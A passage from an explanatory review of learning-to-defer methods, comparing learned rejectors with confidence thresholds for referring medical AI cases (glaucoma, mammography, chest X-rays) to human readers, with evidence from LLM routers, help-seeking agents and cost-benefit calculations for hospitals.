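| Two-stage learned rule | 44.2% → 0% | 98.1% → 99.1% |
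| Softmax | 53.2% → 4.2% | 93.8% → 84.6% |
| Ensemble | 49.4% → 4.2% | 97.6% → 97.4% |
| SWAG | 70.5% → 70.8% | 84.8% → 21.4% |
| Bayesian network | 39.0% → 16.7% | 95.8% → 91.5% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 64.6% → 29.2% | 88.5% → 81.2% |

None of the models was usable. SWAG, which had been the most robust to noise, would have misclassified almost four in five healthy eyes as diseased. The detection rates are all multiples of 1/24, which suggests that the test included only about 24 eyes with glaucoma, but the failures are too large to all be due to chance.

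The researchers concluded that there was no point in testing referral on these images. A hospital would still want to know how many of them each rule would have referred. The system would have failed safely if a threshold set on the original images had sent nearly all the new ones to a reader, but the hospital would have had no warning if the networks were confidently wrong.

The strongest comparison in favour of uncertainty covered one dataset, two learned rules and artificially damaged images. It did not involve a reader, and its one test with a new camera was inconclusive.

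### A fixed threshold on shifted images

Band and colleagues' 2022 benchmark was an early test of uncertainty scores across countries, applying models to retina images from India. Ranking the new images by uncertainty shows whether the score still identifies the AI's errors, but not how an unadjusted threshold performs.

In the earlier example, a threshold refers 200 of 1,000 cases and leaves 30 AI errors among the other 800. Suppose a new camera makes the network more confident without changing any diagnosis, and half of the 200 cases now fall below the threshold. If those cases contain half of the AI's errors on the 200, the AI keeps 25 more errors, or 55 in 900 cases. The retained error rises from 3.75% to 6.1%, and with a reader who errs on 10% of referred cases, the system error rises from 5% to 6.5%. The referral rate has halved, so the hospital can notice the problem and reset the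 threshold. Resetting does not help if the camera has also changed which cases look uncertain.

Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, look for scores that keep the right order on shifted data. They treat the choice as a statistical test between two hypotheses, that the AI's answer is right and that it is wrong. By a classical result, the Neyman-Pearson lemma, the best score is

s(x) = p(x | AI right) / p(x | AI wrong)

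which compares how common cases like x are among the AI's correct answers and among its errors. For any given share of correct answers that the system sends away, a threshold on this ratio lets through the fewest wrong ones.

Softmax confidence gives the same order as this ratio if the network's stated confidence matches its actual accuracy, but in deep networks it often doesn't. The researchers therefore tested other scores, including the margin between the network's two highest raw outputs, before softmax. If a network is overconfident only because all its outputs are too large by the same factor, this margin still ranks cases in the same order. When there are only two possible answers, such as "glaucoma" and "healthy", the margin and softmax confidence always rank cases identically.

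Another of their scores is high when an image is close to the training images the AI got right and far from those it got wrong. Heng and Soh found that their methods consistently did better than existing scores on general image and language benchmarks when the inputs changed, for example from photographs of cats to paintings of cats.

This approach keeps the single threshold and needs no reader data, but the score itself has to be fitted. The hospital needs access to the network's internal representation of each image, which a commercial product may not provide. It also needs enough AI errors to form the second group, and a network that has nearly memorised its training images makes few errors on them. Either side of this dispute can therefore involve learning, and a score fitted at one site may not work at another.

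### When the reader changes

A change of reader affects learned rules and threshold rules differently. In the earlier example with two types of case, the AI errs on 20% of the cases of each type. The learned rule refers the 500 type A cases, while a hospital using a threshold has to pick 500 of the 1,000 cases at random.

Now suppose a different reader takes over, with the same average accuracy.

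| Reader | Errors on type A / type B | Total errors, learned rule | Total errors, threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reader in the training data | 5% / 30% | 125 | 187.5 |
| Equally good at both types | 17.5% / 17.5% | 187.5 | 187.5 |
| Opposite strengths | 30% / 5% | 250 | 187.5 |

In this example, the learned rule loses its advantage with the second reader, who lacks the pattern it learned, but it does no worse than the threshold. With the third reader, who has the reverse pattern, the rule refers exactly the wrong cases and leads to more than the 200 errors the AI would make alone.

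The learned rule can keep its advantage even when some readers have the opposite strengths. If a quarter of the cases go to such readers and the rest to readers with the original strengths, its expected total is about 156 errors, compared with 187.5 for the threshold. The two rules have the same expected total when the cases are split equally between the two groups.

The lesson is less reassuring when the AI is more uncertain about one type than the other, because relying on a pattern that a new reader lacks is harmless only if the rule gave up nothing to exploit it. Suppose the AI errs on 15% of type A cases and 25% of type B. With the original reader, the learned rule still refers type A, which leaves 150 errors, while a threshold refers the more uncertain type B cases and leaves 225. With a reader who errs on 17.5% of everything, the learned rule leaves 212.5 errors and the threshold 162.5.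 The learned rule does worse with this reader because it leaves the AI with the cases it more often gets wrong, in order to use a strength that only the original reader had.

Radiologists share much of their training, so a complete reversal of readers' strengths is unlikely across a whole service. But a hospital could come close if it replaced a specialist in one kind of abnormality with a specialist in another. CoDoC's gains with unfamiliar readers from the same British programme are consistent with reversals being rare, although its rule learns little about individual readers.

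### Rules that adapt to an unfamiliar reader

Supporters of learned rejectors reply that a rule can learn how readers differ instead of memorising one reader. In *Learning to Defer to a Population*, Tailor, Patra and colleagues (2024) train a rejector on many readers and give it a small sample of each new reader's past decisions. They suggest that a radiologist could supply this sample by reading a few old cases before starting a shift.

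They tried two ways of using the sample. One starts with a rejector for the average reader and adjusts its weights to fit the new reader's decisions. The other uses a second network to condense the sample into a short numerical description, which the rejector takes as an extra input. A refinement gives more weight to past cases that resemble the current one, so a reader's record on cars matters most when the image shows a car.

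An experiment on artificial data shows the benefit of adapting the referral rule to the reader. The three readers were right 1%, 80% and 95% of the time, and the AI could only guess on one group of cases. A rule trained for the average reader referred the same cases whoever was on duty. The adaptive rule referred no cases to the worst reader, but referred every case in the group where the AI was guessing to the best reader.

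Tailor and colleagues ran their main tests on everyday photographs, traffic signs and skin lesions. They simulated ten readers for training, then replaced five of them with new ones for the test. Each reader was always right on certain categories, such as one kind of skin lesion, and less reliable on the rest. The adaptive rules' lead over the average-reader rule shrank as the readers became more alike. When they capped the number of referrals, the version with the second network kept its lead on traffic signs and skin lesions only if the readers differed greatly.

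All these tests compared adaptation with a learned rule for the average reader, so they do not show whether adaptation is better than a plain threshold. Real readers' strengths are also less clear-cut than perfect accuracy on one category.

Each new reader's sample contained 50 cases for photographs and traffic signs and 140 for skin lesions. In the example with two types, 50 cases would be plenty, because a reader who errs on 5% of type A and 30% of type B has only about a 1% chance of making at least as many errors on 25 type A cases as on 25 type B cases. If the error rates were 15% and 20%, the chance would be about 40%. A short sample can therefore reveal a large reversal but not a modest difference. For a rare disease, the hospital would have to select the cases so that enough of them show it.

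Adaptation also takes computing time. Adjusting the weights increased the time to process 5,000 images from about 10 seconds to 248. The second network needed only 15 seconds, but each round of training took almost four times as long. When the researchers withheld the sample, the second network left nearly 99% of cases to the AI. They call this safe, but it is safe only if the AI is good enough to work alone.

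### Readers unlike any in training

An adaptive rule can also fit too closely to the readers it learned from. In *Expert-Agnostic Learning to Defer*, Strong, Saha and colleagues (2025) found that Tailor and colleagues' method had difficulty with readers whose strengths differed from those of all the training readers. For instance, if no training reader specialised in a particular skin lesion, the rule had no examples from which to learn what such a specialist's record looks like.

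Their solution describes each reader by an estimated accuracy for each diagnosis. If a reader was right on t of n past cases with a given diagnosis, the estimate is

estimated accuracy = (t + 1) / (n + 2)

A reader with nine right out of ten gets an estimate of 83%, and one with two out of two gets 75%, because two cases are weak evidence. The rejector compares these estimates and their certainty with the AI's confidence. This comparison doesn't require the diagnosis, so the rejector can apply it to a speciality that wasn't in its training data. A hospital can also enter what it already knows about a reader as a starting estimate.

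Strong and colleagues report that, with unfamiliar readers, their method improved on earlier ones by up to 28% in relative terms on four medical image sets. The method does not need readers' decisions on the main training images, but it still needs a sample of each reader's past decisions. *Identity-Free Deferral For Unseen Experts*, which develops the idea further, reports better results with unfamiliar readers on medical images and on everyday photographs with real people's answers.

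This repair also makes the rule easier to inspect. The hospital can print the table of estimated accuracies and check whether the estimates are plausible, which it can't do with a numerical description produced by a second network. But the rejector that uses the table is still a trained model.

### Readers who tire

Even the same reader's performance can change during a shift. Mou and colleagues trained two versions of a rejector to account for this. One has a separate "refer" output for each position in the working session. The other is a recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from case to case, including whether the reader was right on cases already referred.

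They compared both with an ordinary learned rejector that ignores time. The table gives the results for the recurrent version.

| Task | How the simulated reader changes | Ordinary rule | Time-aware rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Sharp decline late in the session | 90.4% | 93.7% |
| Photographs | Temporary lapse | 91.5% | 93.7% |
| Photographs | Improves, then declines | 93.9% | 94.8% |
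| Tweets | Steady decline | 90.7% | 92.1% |
| Tweets | Warms up, then tires | 91.1% | 92.5% |
| Tweets | Improves with practice | 93.0% | 93.9% |
| Chest X-rays | Tires over a working week | AUC 0.792 | AUC 0.836 |
| Chest X-rays, emergency department | Tires over a working week | AUC 0.774 | AUC 0.806 |

The patterns for the photographs came from three real people who had each labelled 200 images. When the researchers replayed these people's actual answers, the gains were 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points, and the last was too small to distinguish from chance. The three people were far from typical, because the researchers chose them from the only 18 people, out of 2,571 in the collection, whose accuracy had fallen by more than 10 points between the first and second halves of their session.

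The chest X-ray result needs more caution because the simulation exaggerated the effects of fatigue. The researchers took the timing of fatigue from a study of 117,402 radiology reports and scaled it to the range of accuracy seen among real radiologists. The resulting changes in accuracy were too small to affect the referral decisions, so they enlarged the changes until the simulated radiologist's accuracy ranged from about 50% to 100%, which they describe as a stress test. The gain of 0.044 in AUC is therefore not an estimate of what a hospital would get, although the 11-point fall in specificity that they cite from mammography suggests that fatigue can matter.

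Mou and colleagues did not test a plain threshold, but their simulated readers were equally accurate on every case at a given moment, so the ideal rule in their experiments is a confidence threshold that changes with time. Suppose a reader is right on 95% of cases in the morning and 80% late in the day. If the AI's confidence is accurate, it should refer cases on which it is less than 95% confident in the morning and less than 80% confident later. With the softmax score, that means raising the uncertainty threshold from 0.1 to 0.4. A hospital could publish both thresholds in a timetable. Whether this would capture most of the gain is untested, but the time pattern alone accounted for most of it. Withholding all information about the reader's recent answers reduced the recurrent version's performance by at most 0.36 points on the photographs.

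That information was more useful when the reader departed from the usual pattern. For the person with the sharp late decline, it was worth 0.58 points during an unexpected 15-point drop in accuracy. Delay made it less useful. With the usual pattern, its value fell from 0.36 to 0.15 points when outcomes were delivered only every ten cases. In breast screening, a hospital may wait years to learn whether a reader missed a cancer.

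The recurrent version could also fit its training pattern too closely. When the researchers extended the sessions from 50 to 60 images and made the reader 10 points less accurate than at the end of training, the recurrent version did 1.6 points worse than the ordinary rule for one of the three people. The simpler version, which reused its last "refer" output, did better than the ordinary rule in every such test.

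### What the repairs require

With these methods, a learned rule can keep working when its reader changes, at least in simulations. However, the methods collect more information about readers, some of it sensitive. Mou and colleagues warn that a running record of a radiologist's errors could be used to monitor staff. A system that classifies a reader as tired also makes more decisions itself, just when the reader is least able to catch its mistakes. If it stops referring cases to that reader, it can't detect that the reader has recovered.

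Dang, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) address that last problem in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* by letting the system keep learning during use. Their method handles readers who come and go and whose skills change, and the only feedback it needs is whether the chosen decision-maker was right. They tested it on news articles with three simulated experts, each of whom knew two of the four subject categories. It learned to send articles to experts who were good at them, even as the experts' availability and knowledge changed.

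The system sometimes has to choose at random so that it keeps learning about every option. In the version with the broadest mathematical guarantee, the probability of a random choice for case number t is t^(−1/3), capped at one half. This probability is 10% at the thousandth case and averages about 7% over the first 10,000. The system chooses among the AI's possible answers as well as the experts, so in a hospital some patients would get a diagnosis chosen at random. A hospital could limit the random choices to extra referrals, but Dang and colleagues' guarantee does not cover that version. The rule would also change after every case, so a hospital could not validate it once and then freeze it.

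A simpler fix is to keep information about readers separate from any trained rejector. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) uses conformal prediction, which gives each case a set of possible answers designed to include the right one with a chosen probability. When the set leaves the answer in doubt, the system refers the case to the expert whose results on a small assessment best suit it. With little data, this method matched or did better than learned rules while using up to 91.3% fewer expert labels. If a reader leaves, the hospital can assess the replacement instead of retraining the system.

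## When the added complexity pays

Repairs like these make a learned rejector last longer but also raise its cost. Whether the rejector is worth the money depends on conditions a hospital can check, mostly with data it would need anyway.

| Condition | How to check it |
|---|---|
| Readers' accuracy varies widely among cases with the same AI uncertainty | Group past cases by uncertainty score and compare readers' error rates by type of case within each group |
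| Something known before referral predicts the variation | Find the pattern in half of the reader data and see whether it holds in the other half |
| Readers and sites are stable | Compare readers with one another, and look at staff turnover and planned changes of equipment |
| Reader data are plentiful | Count the cases on which either the AI or the reader was right, but not both |
| The gain survives a fair comparison | Test the rejector on new cases against a well-tuned threshold at the same referral rate |

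Jitkrittum and colleagues point out that when nothing predicts the second decider's mistakes, a learned rule may do no better than assume the same error rate for every case, which makes it equivalent to a confidence threshold. The hospital then loses only the money it spent on the learned rule. If there is too little data, the rule may instead fit chance patterns and do worse than the threshold it replaced.

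Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, in *Post-hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, give an upper limit for the damage that poor estimates can do. Their rule estimates the AI's and the reader's chances of being right and compares them. On a scale where each error costs 1, its extra loss compared with the ideal rule satisfies

extra loss ≤ k × (average error in the AI's probabilities) + 2 × (average error in the reader's estimated error rate)

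where k is the most that a referral can cost, counting both the reader's time and a possible mistake. Even if the AI's probabilities are perfect, estimates of the reader's error rate that are off by 3 percentage points on average could cost up to 6 points. The real loss is usually smaller, because a bad estimate does no harm unless it changes a referral. But the gains at stake are small too. In Shah and colleagues' main comparison, taking account of the reader added 2 points at a 20% budget.

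### Weighing errors avoided against costs

A learned rejector pays for itself if

N × v × [(1 − q) × G − q × L] > D + m × V

The left side is the value of the errors the rejector avoids. N is the number of cases the system handles while the rejector is in use, and v is the value of avoiding one error. G is how much the rejector lowers the system error, compared with a threshold, when the readers resemble those in its training data. L is how much it raises the system error when they don't, and q is the share of cases that go to such readers, so q × L is the expected loss from a change of readers. On the right side, D is the cost of the reader data, and m is the number of extra validations, each costing V.

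The readers' time cancels out because both rules refer the same number of cases. If missed cancers and false alarms differ in value, the hospital has to calculate the left side separately for each type of error and add the results.

In the example with two types of case, the learned rule makes 62.5 fewer errors per 1,000 cases than the threshold with the original readers, but 62.5 more with readers whose strengths are reversed. Leaving aside any other drawbacks of the learned rule, its advantage disappears once half of the cases go to the reversed readers.

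Suppose the reader data cost $50,000, the rejector needs four extra validations at $25,000 each, and avoiding an error is worth $500. The total cost of $150,000 equals the value of avoiding 300 errors. The table shows the result for a hospital with 10,000 cases.

| Cases going to reversed readers | Errors avoided | Errors avoided minus 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 625 | +325 |
| 10% | 500 | +200 |
| 26% | 300 | 0 |
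| 40% | 125 | −175 |
| 50% | 0 | −300 |

The costs lower the break-even share from 50% to 26%. A service with 100,000 cases and the same costs would break even at 48%, while one with fewer than 4,800 cases would lose money even if its readers never changed. The example also favors the learned rule by assuming a larger gain than the 0.9 percentage points in Shah and colleagues' wider test at a 20% budget. With that smaller gain, a hospital with stable readers would need about 33,000 cases to recover the $150,000.

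The learned rule's gain with one kind of reader can differ in size from its loss with another. In the earlier variant where the AI was more uncertain about type B cases, the rule saved 75 errors per 1,000 with the original reader and added 50 with a reader who was equally good at both types. Ignoring costs, the gain and loss would cancel out if 60% of cases went to the second kind of reader.

### Evidence from referral between models

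Few hospitals have enough reader data to test these conditions properly. Researchers studying referral from a small AI model to a larger one can run every case through both, so they can see more clearly when a learned rule helps.

Besides the specialist in dogs, Jitkrittum and colleagues found two other situations in which a confidence threshold did badly. In the first, they gave random labels to the training images in 10 or 25 of 100 classes. Neither model could learn those classes, so the threshold wasted referrals on images that the larger model also got wrong. The learned rules did not refer such images. In the second, some classes had only a tenth as many training images as the rest. The larger model did better on these rare classes, and a learned rule could detect this.

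The same paper shows that the advantage is easily lost. When the dog specialist was also trained on 8% of the other images, its mistakes became harder to predict. One learned rule then did well on its training cases but failed on new ones, even though it was a small network with hidden layers of 64 and 16 units.

Soen and colleagues extended these tests to medical images in 2026 and compared several learned rules. Their own method came first or second whenever they had corrupted the data or made the second model a specialist. An older learned method did as badly as the plain threshold on skin images when the second model was a specialist. On tissue images, the older method did well at referral rates below about 30% but clearly worse than theirs at higher rates. Because results depend so much on the choice of method, a hospital can't assume that one learned rule will work because another did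 in a published test.

These results also favour learning because Soen and colleagues trained and tested every rejector on clean cases, so conditions never changed for the rejector itself.

### Routers for language models

A router sends each question to one of several language models, usually to save money. Routers have far more training data than any medical rejector, and recent benchmarks have compared many of them on equal terms.

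Li (2025), in *Rethinking Predictive LLM Routing*, tested a very simple nearest-neighbour router, which finds the 100 past questions most similar to a new one and uses the models' records on those questions to choose a model. Li then tested each router on data sets other than the one it had learned from. The scores combine accuracy and cost and are out of 100.

| Router | Familiar data | New data | Drop |
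|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 76.5 | 73.9 | 2.6 |
| Linear model | 77.0 | 73.7 | 3.3 |
| Small neural network | 76.5 | 72.2 | 4.2 |
| Attention-based network | 76.7 | 72.2 | 4.5 |
| Linear matrix factorisation | 76.6 | 70.0 | 6.7 |

The simplest router, nearest neighbours, had the smallest drop in performance on unfamiliar data, and the elaborate ones had no real advantage even on familiar data. But complexity doesn't fully explain the drops, because a linear method had the largest one. Nearest neighbours is also a simple learned rule that needs a record of which model got which question right, so its success doesn't show that a confidence threshold would have been enough.

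Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Routing Plateau*, compared 21 routers on five benchmarks. The best five, which included nearest neighbours, differed by 0.22 percentage points on average. The best routers were 10.6 to 29.4 points less accurate than an oracle that picks a model with the right answer whenever there is one. On the researchers' own benchmark, 93% of this gap remained when they had each model answer ten times and counted the majority result, so little of it was luck.

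Lu and colleagues increased the training set from about 23,000 questions to 302,000, used larger networks to read the questions and trained them fully, but accuracy rose by an average of only 1.24 points. The routers had mostly learned which models were good overall, and they failed on questions that only a few models could answer. Such questions made up 14% of this benchmark and accounted for 65% of the gap.

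Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMRouterBench*, reached a similar conclusion with 33 models and 21 data sets. Several recent routers, including the commercial service OpenRouter, did not reliably beat the best single model. The leading routers did about as well as a rule that assigns each data set to the model that performs best on it. A printed list matching subjects to models would therefore capture most of what these routers had learned, as a table of 14 findings would for Sun and colleagues' chest X-ray rejector.

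### When confidence itself is a poor guide

None of these comparisons tests a learned rule directly against a threshold on the model's confidence. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Towards Fair and Comprehensive Evaluation of Routers in Collaborative LLM Systems*, using a small Llama model that could pass questions to GPT-5. They scored how well each signal separated the questions the small model got right from those it got wrong, with 50 being chance and 100 perfect.

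| Signal | Familiar data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| The small model's own assessment | 50.0 | 50.5 |
| Entropy of its output | 49.0 | 51.3 |
| Differences in meaning among repeated answers | 57.3 | 54.8 |
| Network trained on the question's text | 59.5 | 55.2 |
| Probe trained on the small model's internal state | 68.7 | 65.5 |

The ordinary confidence scores were useless here at any threshold. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) describes the same problem in the models it tested, whose output had almost no entropy whether they were right or wrong.

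The probe was clearly better on both familiar and new data. But Wu and colleagues trained it to predict the small model's mistakes, without considering what GPT-5 was good at. Like one of Heng and Soh's scores, it is a learned uncertainty score that needs no reader data. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) reports that Chuang and colleagues compared eight measures of uncertainty and found that trained probes and perplexity were both better than the model's stated confidence. Perplexity needs no training and measures how improbable the model's own text is according to the model.

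The probe's better score led to a modest gain in accuracy. When GPT-5 answered at most about 30% of the questions, the system was roughly 2 points more accurate with the probe than with the best alternative, on both familiar and new data. The probe also needed varied training data. A probe trained only on general instructions scored 48 on a difficult knowledge test, no better than chance, while one trained on three kinds of questions scored 61. Probes trained on 1,000 examples from each source did much worse than those trained on 4,000, but increasing the number to 8,000 made little difference.

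Learned routers can also refer cases by type, as in the glaucoma example. *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (2025) found that a router trained on people's preferences between answers sent most or all maths and coding questions to the stronger model. Such a rule spends money on easy sums while appearing to route by difficulty.

### What does not carry over to human readers

In most of these studies, the second model is much stronger than the first. GPT-5 is better than a small Llama model at nearly everything, so there is little to learn about where GPT-5 is weak. Radiologists and mammography AI are much closer in accuracy, and each catches cancers that the other misses. Learning about the second decider could therefore be more valuable in medicine than in routing.

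A router also has less information than a rejector. It usually chooses a model before any has tried to answer, whereas a rejector already has the AI's score for the case. Lu and colleagues suspect that routers will need at least part of an answer to improve much further. The plateau they found for routers therefore doesn't limit what a rejector can achieve.

Human decisions are more expensive to collect than model answers. Li, Zhang and colleagues collected 161,520 answers from leading models for $2,772, or less than two cents each, including the cost of grading some of them. No hospital can buy radiologists' decisions at that price, and many of the true diagnoses are not known for years. A frozen model also gives similar answers all day, regardless of which cases a router has already removed, whereas radiologists tire, and the mix of referred cases can affect their judgement.

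The routing studies are most useful as a warning that more data may help little. If ten times as many questions add about a point of accuracy, a hospital's disappointing rejector is unlikely to improve much from collecting more cases of the same kind.

### Agents that ask for help

Deciding when to ask for help is harder for an AI agent that carries out a task in many steps, because it can ask at any step and must also decide when to take over again. In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) compared 23 methods in 19 simulated settings, including mazes, video games and tasks for a robot arm. The agent had mastered easier versions of the tasks without an expert, then faced harder or altered versions with one available. The score was the reward earned minus a penalty for each step under the expert's control, averaged over a range of penalties.

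The agent could not practise with the expert, so the researchers set its thresholds using a simulated pairing. They trained a deliberately weak copy of the agent on a few tasks and used the ordinary agent as the expert, so that the simulated expert was more capable than the weak copy. In 14 of the 19 settings, a method tuned this way gave the best result.

No method was best in more than three settings. Asking for help at random, at a well-chosen rate, was often competitive with more sophisticated methods. In ten settings, thresholds on the agent's confidence did significantly better than a network trained to recognise unfamiliar situations. Tests of a referral rule should therefore include random referral at the same rate, since a rule that cannot beat it is no better than chance at choosing which cases to refer.

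The researchers also trained a policy by trial and error in the new setting itself, with the expert present, and it did much better in ten of the 19 settings. This policy had the experience that the other methods lacked, so the comparison isn't fair, but it shows how much such experience can help. Policies that could observe the surroundings usually did better than those that saw only the agent's internal state or action probabilities, which suggests that an agent's own uncertainty leaves out much of what determines whether help would be useful. All the experts were computer programs, so the study didn't test the policies with people, who may be tired or annoyed by frequent requests.

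An expert's workload can also change the best rule. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, study a language model that passes questions to experts who are always right but can fall behind. They prove that the best policy is a threshold that moves with the queue:

refer if the AI's chance of being right < 1 − M / E

E is the penalty for a wrong answer, and M is the penalty for one more referral, including the delay it causes for later questions. If the penalty is 100 for a wrong answer and 10 for a referral when nobody is waiting, the system should refer answers that are less than 90% likely to be right. If a long queue raises the referral penalty to 40, it should refer only those below 60%. A hospital could print these thresholds in a table by queue length. The rule doesn't depend on what a particular expert is good at, because the experts never make mistakes.

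The system in that study must also estimate how reliable each confidence level is, and it receives the right answer only for questions it refers. If the AI's first few answers at some level happen to be right, the system may stop referring questions at that level and never detect the AI's errors there. Saketos and colleagues' method avoids this by using a cautious estimate of the AI's accuracy, so the system keeps referring questions until it has enough evidence to stop.

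### Deciding in stages

A hospital can start with a threshold rule, which it will need as a comparison anyway, and go on to develop a learned rule only as long as the added complexity still looks worthwhile.

The hospital should tune the threshold carefully by trying several uncertainty scores, setting the two edges of the referred band separately and centring the band on the AI's actual cut-off for calling disease. It should also test a simple table that refers cases by type of exam or patient. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) observes that earlier studies of referral between language models had not checked how well a question's difficulty can be predicted from its text alone. If the table does as well as a trained rejector, the hospital can use the table.

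The next step is to measure how much there is to gain. In *Opportunity Is Not Realizability*, Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026) separate three gains that are easy to confuse: the gain from knowing who will be right on each case, the gain from making the best possible use of the information available beforehand, and the gain a trained rule achieves. In the example with types A and B, the threshold leaves 187.5 errors when it refers 500 of the 1,000 cases.

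| Rule | Errors left | Gain over the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Knows in advance who will be right | 35 | 152.5 |
| Knows only the type of each case | 125 | 62.5 |
| Recognises the type imperfectly, so that four in five referred cases are type A | 150 | 37.5 |

The first row assumes that the AI and the reader make errors independently. No real rule could achieve that result, but a hospital can calculate it from its reader data in an afternoon. If even this gain would not cover the costs, the hospital can stop there. Dvijotham and colleagues' upper-bound test serves the same purpose for rules based only on the AI's score.

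A large possible gain is a much weaker reason to continue. Shihab and colleagues tested eight small language models on four sets of questions. Choosing the best model for each question would have raised accuracy by 9.7 to 30.7 points over the best single model, but the best router gained only 1.4 to 2.6 points. After correcting for having tried eleven rules, the researchers could not rule out a true gain of zero. They also could not rule out a gain of more than 10 points, because each set had at most 300 questions.

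Li's work on routers suggests a further way to check whether the variation is predictable. The models' relative performance on two questions agreed less the more the questions differed, with correlations of about −0.8 and −0.9 on two data sets. A hospital could similarly check whether readers who err on one image tend to err on similar ones. If they don't, a rejector that uses the image has little to learn from it.

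If the possible gain looks large enough, the hospital can train a rejector and log its choices while the threshold continues to decide which cases go to readers. At equal referral rates, the two rules' results can differ only on cases that one refers and the other keeps. The hospital needs extra readings only for cases that the rejector alone would refer. A reader who finds disease on one of these exams has to act on it, so this stage may also help some patients.

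Suppose that each rule refers 2,000 of 10,000 cases and that they agree on 1,500 of these.

| Cases referred by | Number | AI errors | Reader errors | Errors avoided by referral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The threshold only | 500 | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| The rejector only | 500 | 75 | 25 | 50 |

Over 10,000 cases, the rejector would avoid 30 more errors than the threshold, or 0.3 percentage points. If the AI's and readers' errors are independent, the 95% range is roughly 0 to 60, so this sample is barely large enough to show that the gain is real. With 40,000 cases at the same rates, the estimate would be 120 errors, with a range of about 60 to 180. A silent run of only a few weeks will rarely show whether the gain is real, and the hospital also has to wait for diagnoses on the disputed cases.

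The hospital has already spent the $50,000 on reader data, so it should compare the expected gain only with the costs still to come. If those are the four validations at $25,000 each, they total $100,000, the cost of 200 errors. If the rejector prevents 30 errors per 10,000 cases, it would take about 67,000 cases to recover that amount, even with stable readers. A large screening programme might reach that number before its scanners or software change, but a single hospital probably would not.

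Before the silent run starts, the hospital should decide how long it will last and what gain would justify the switch. After switching, the hospital can keep logging the uncertainty score and checking what share of cases go to readers unlike those in the training data. If that share passes the break-even point, the hospital can return to the threshold the same day, provided it has kept the threshold's validation up to date.
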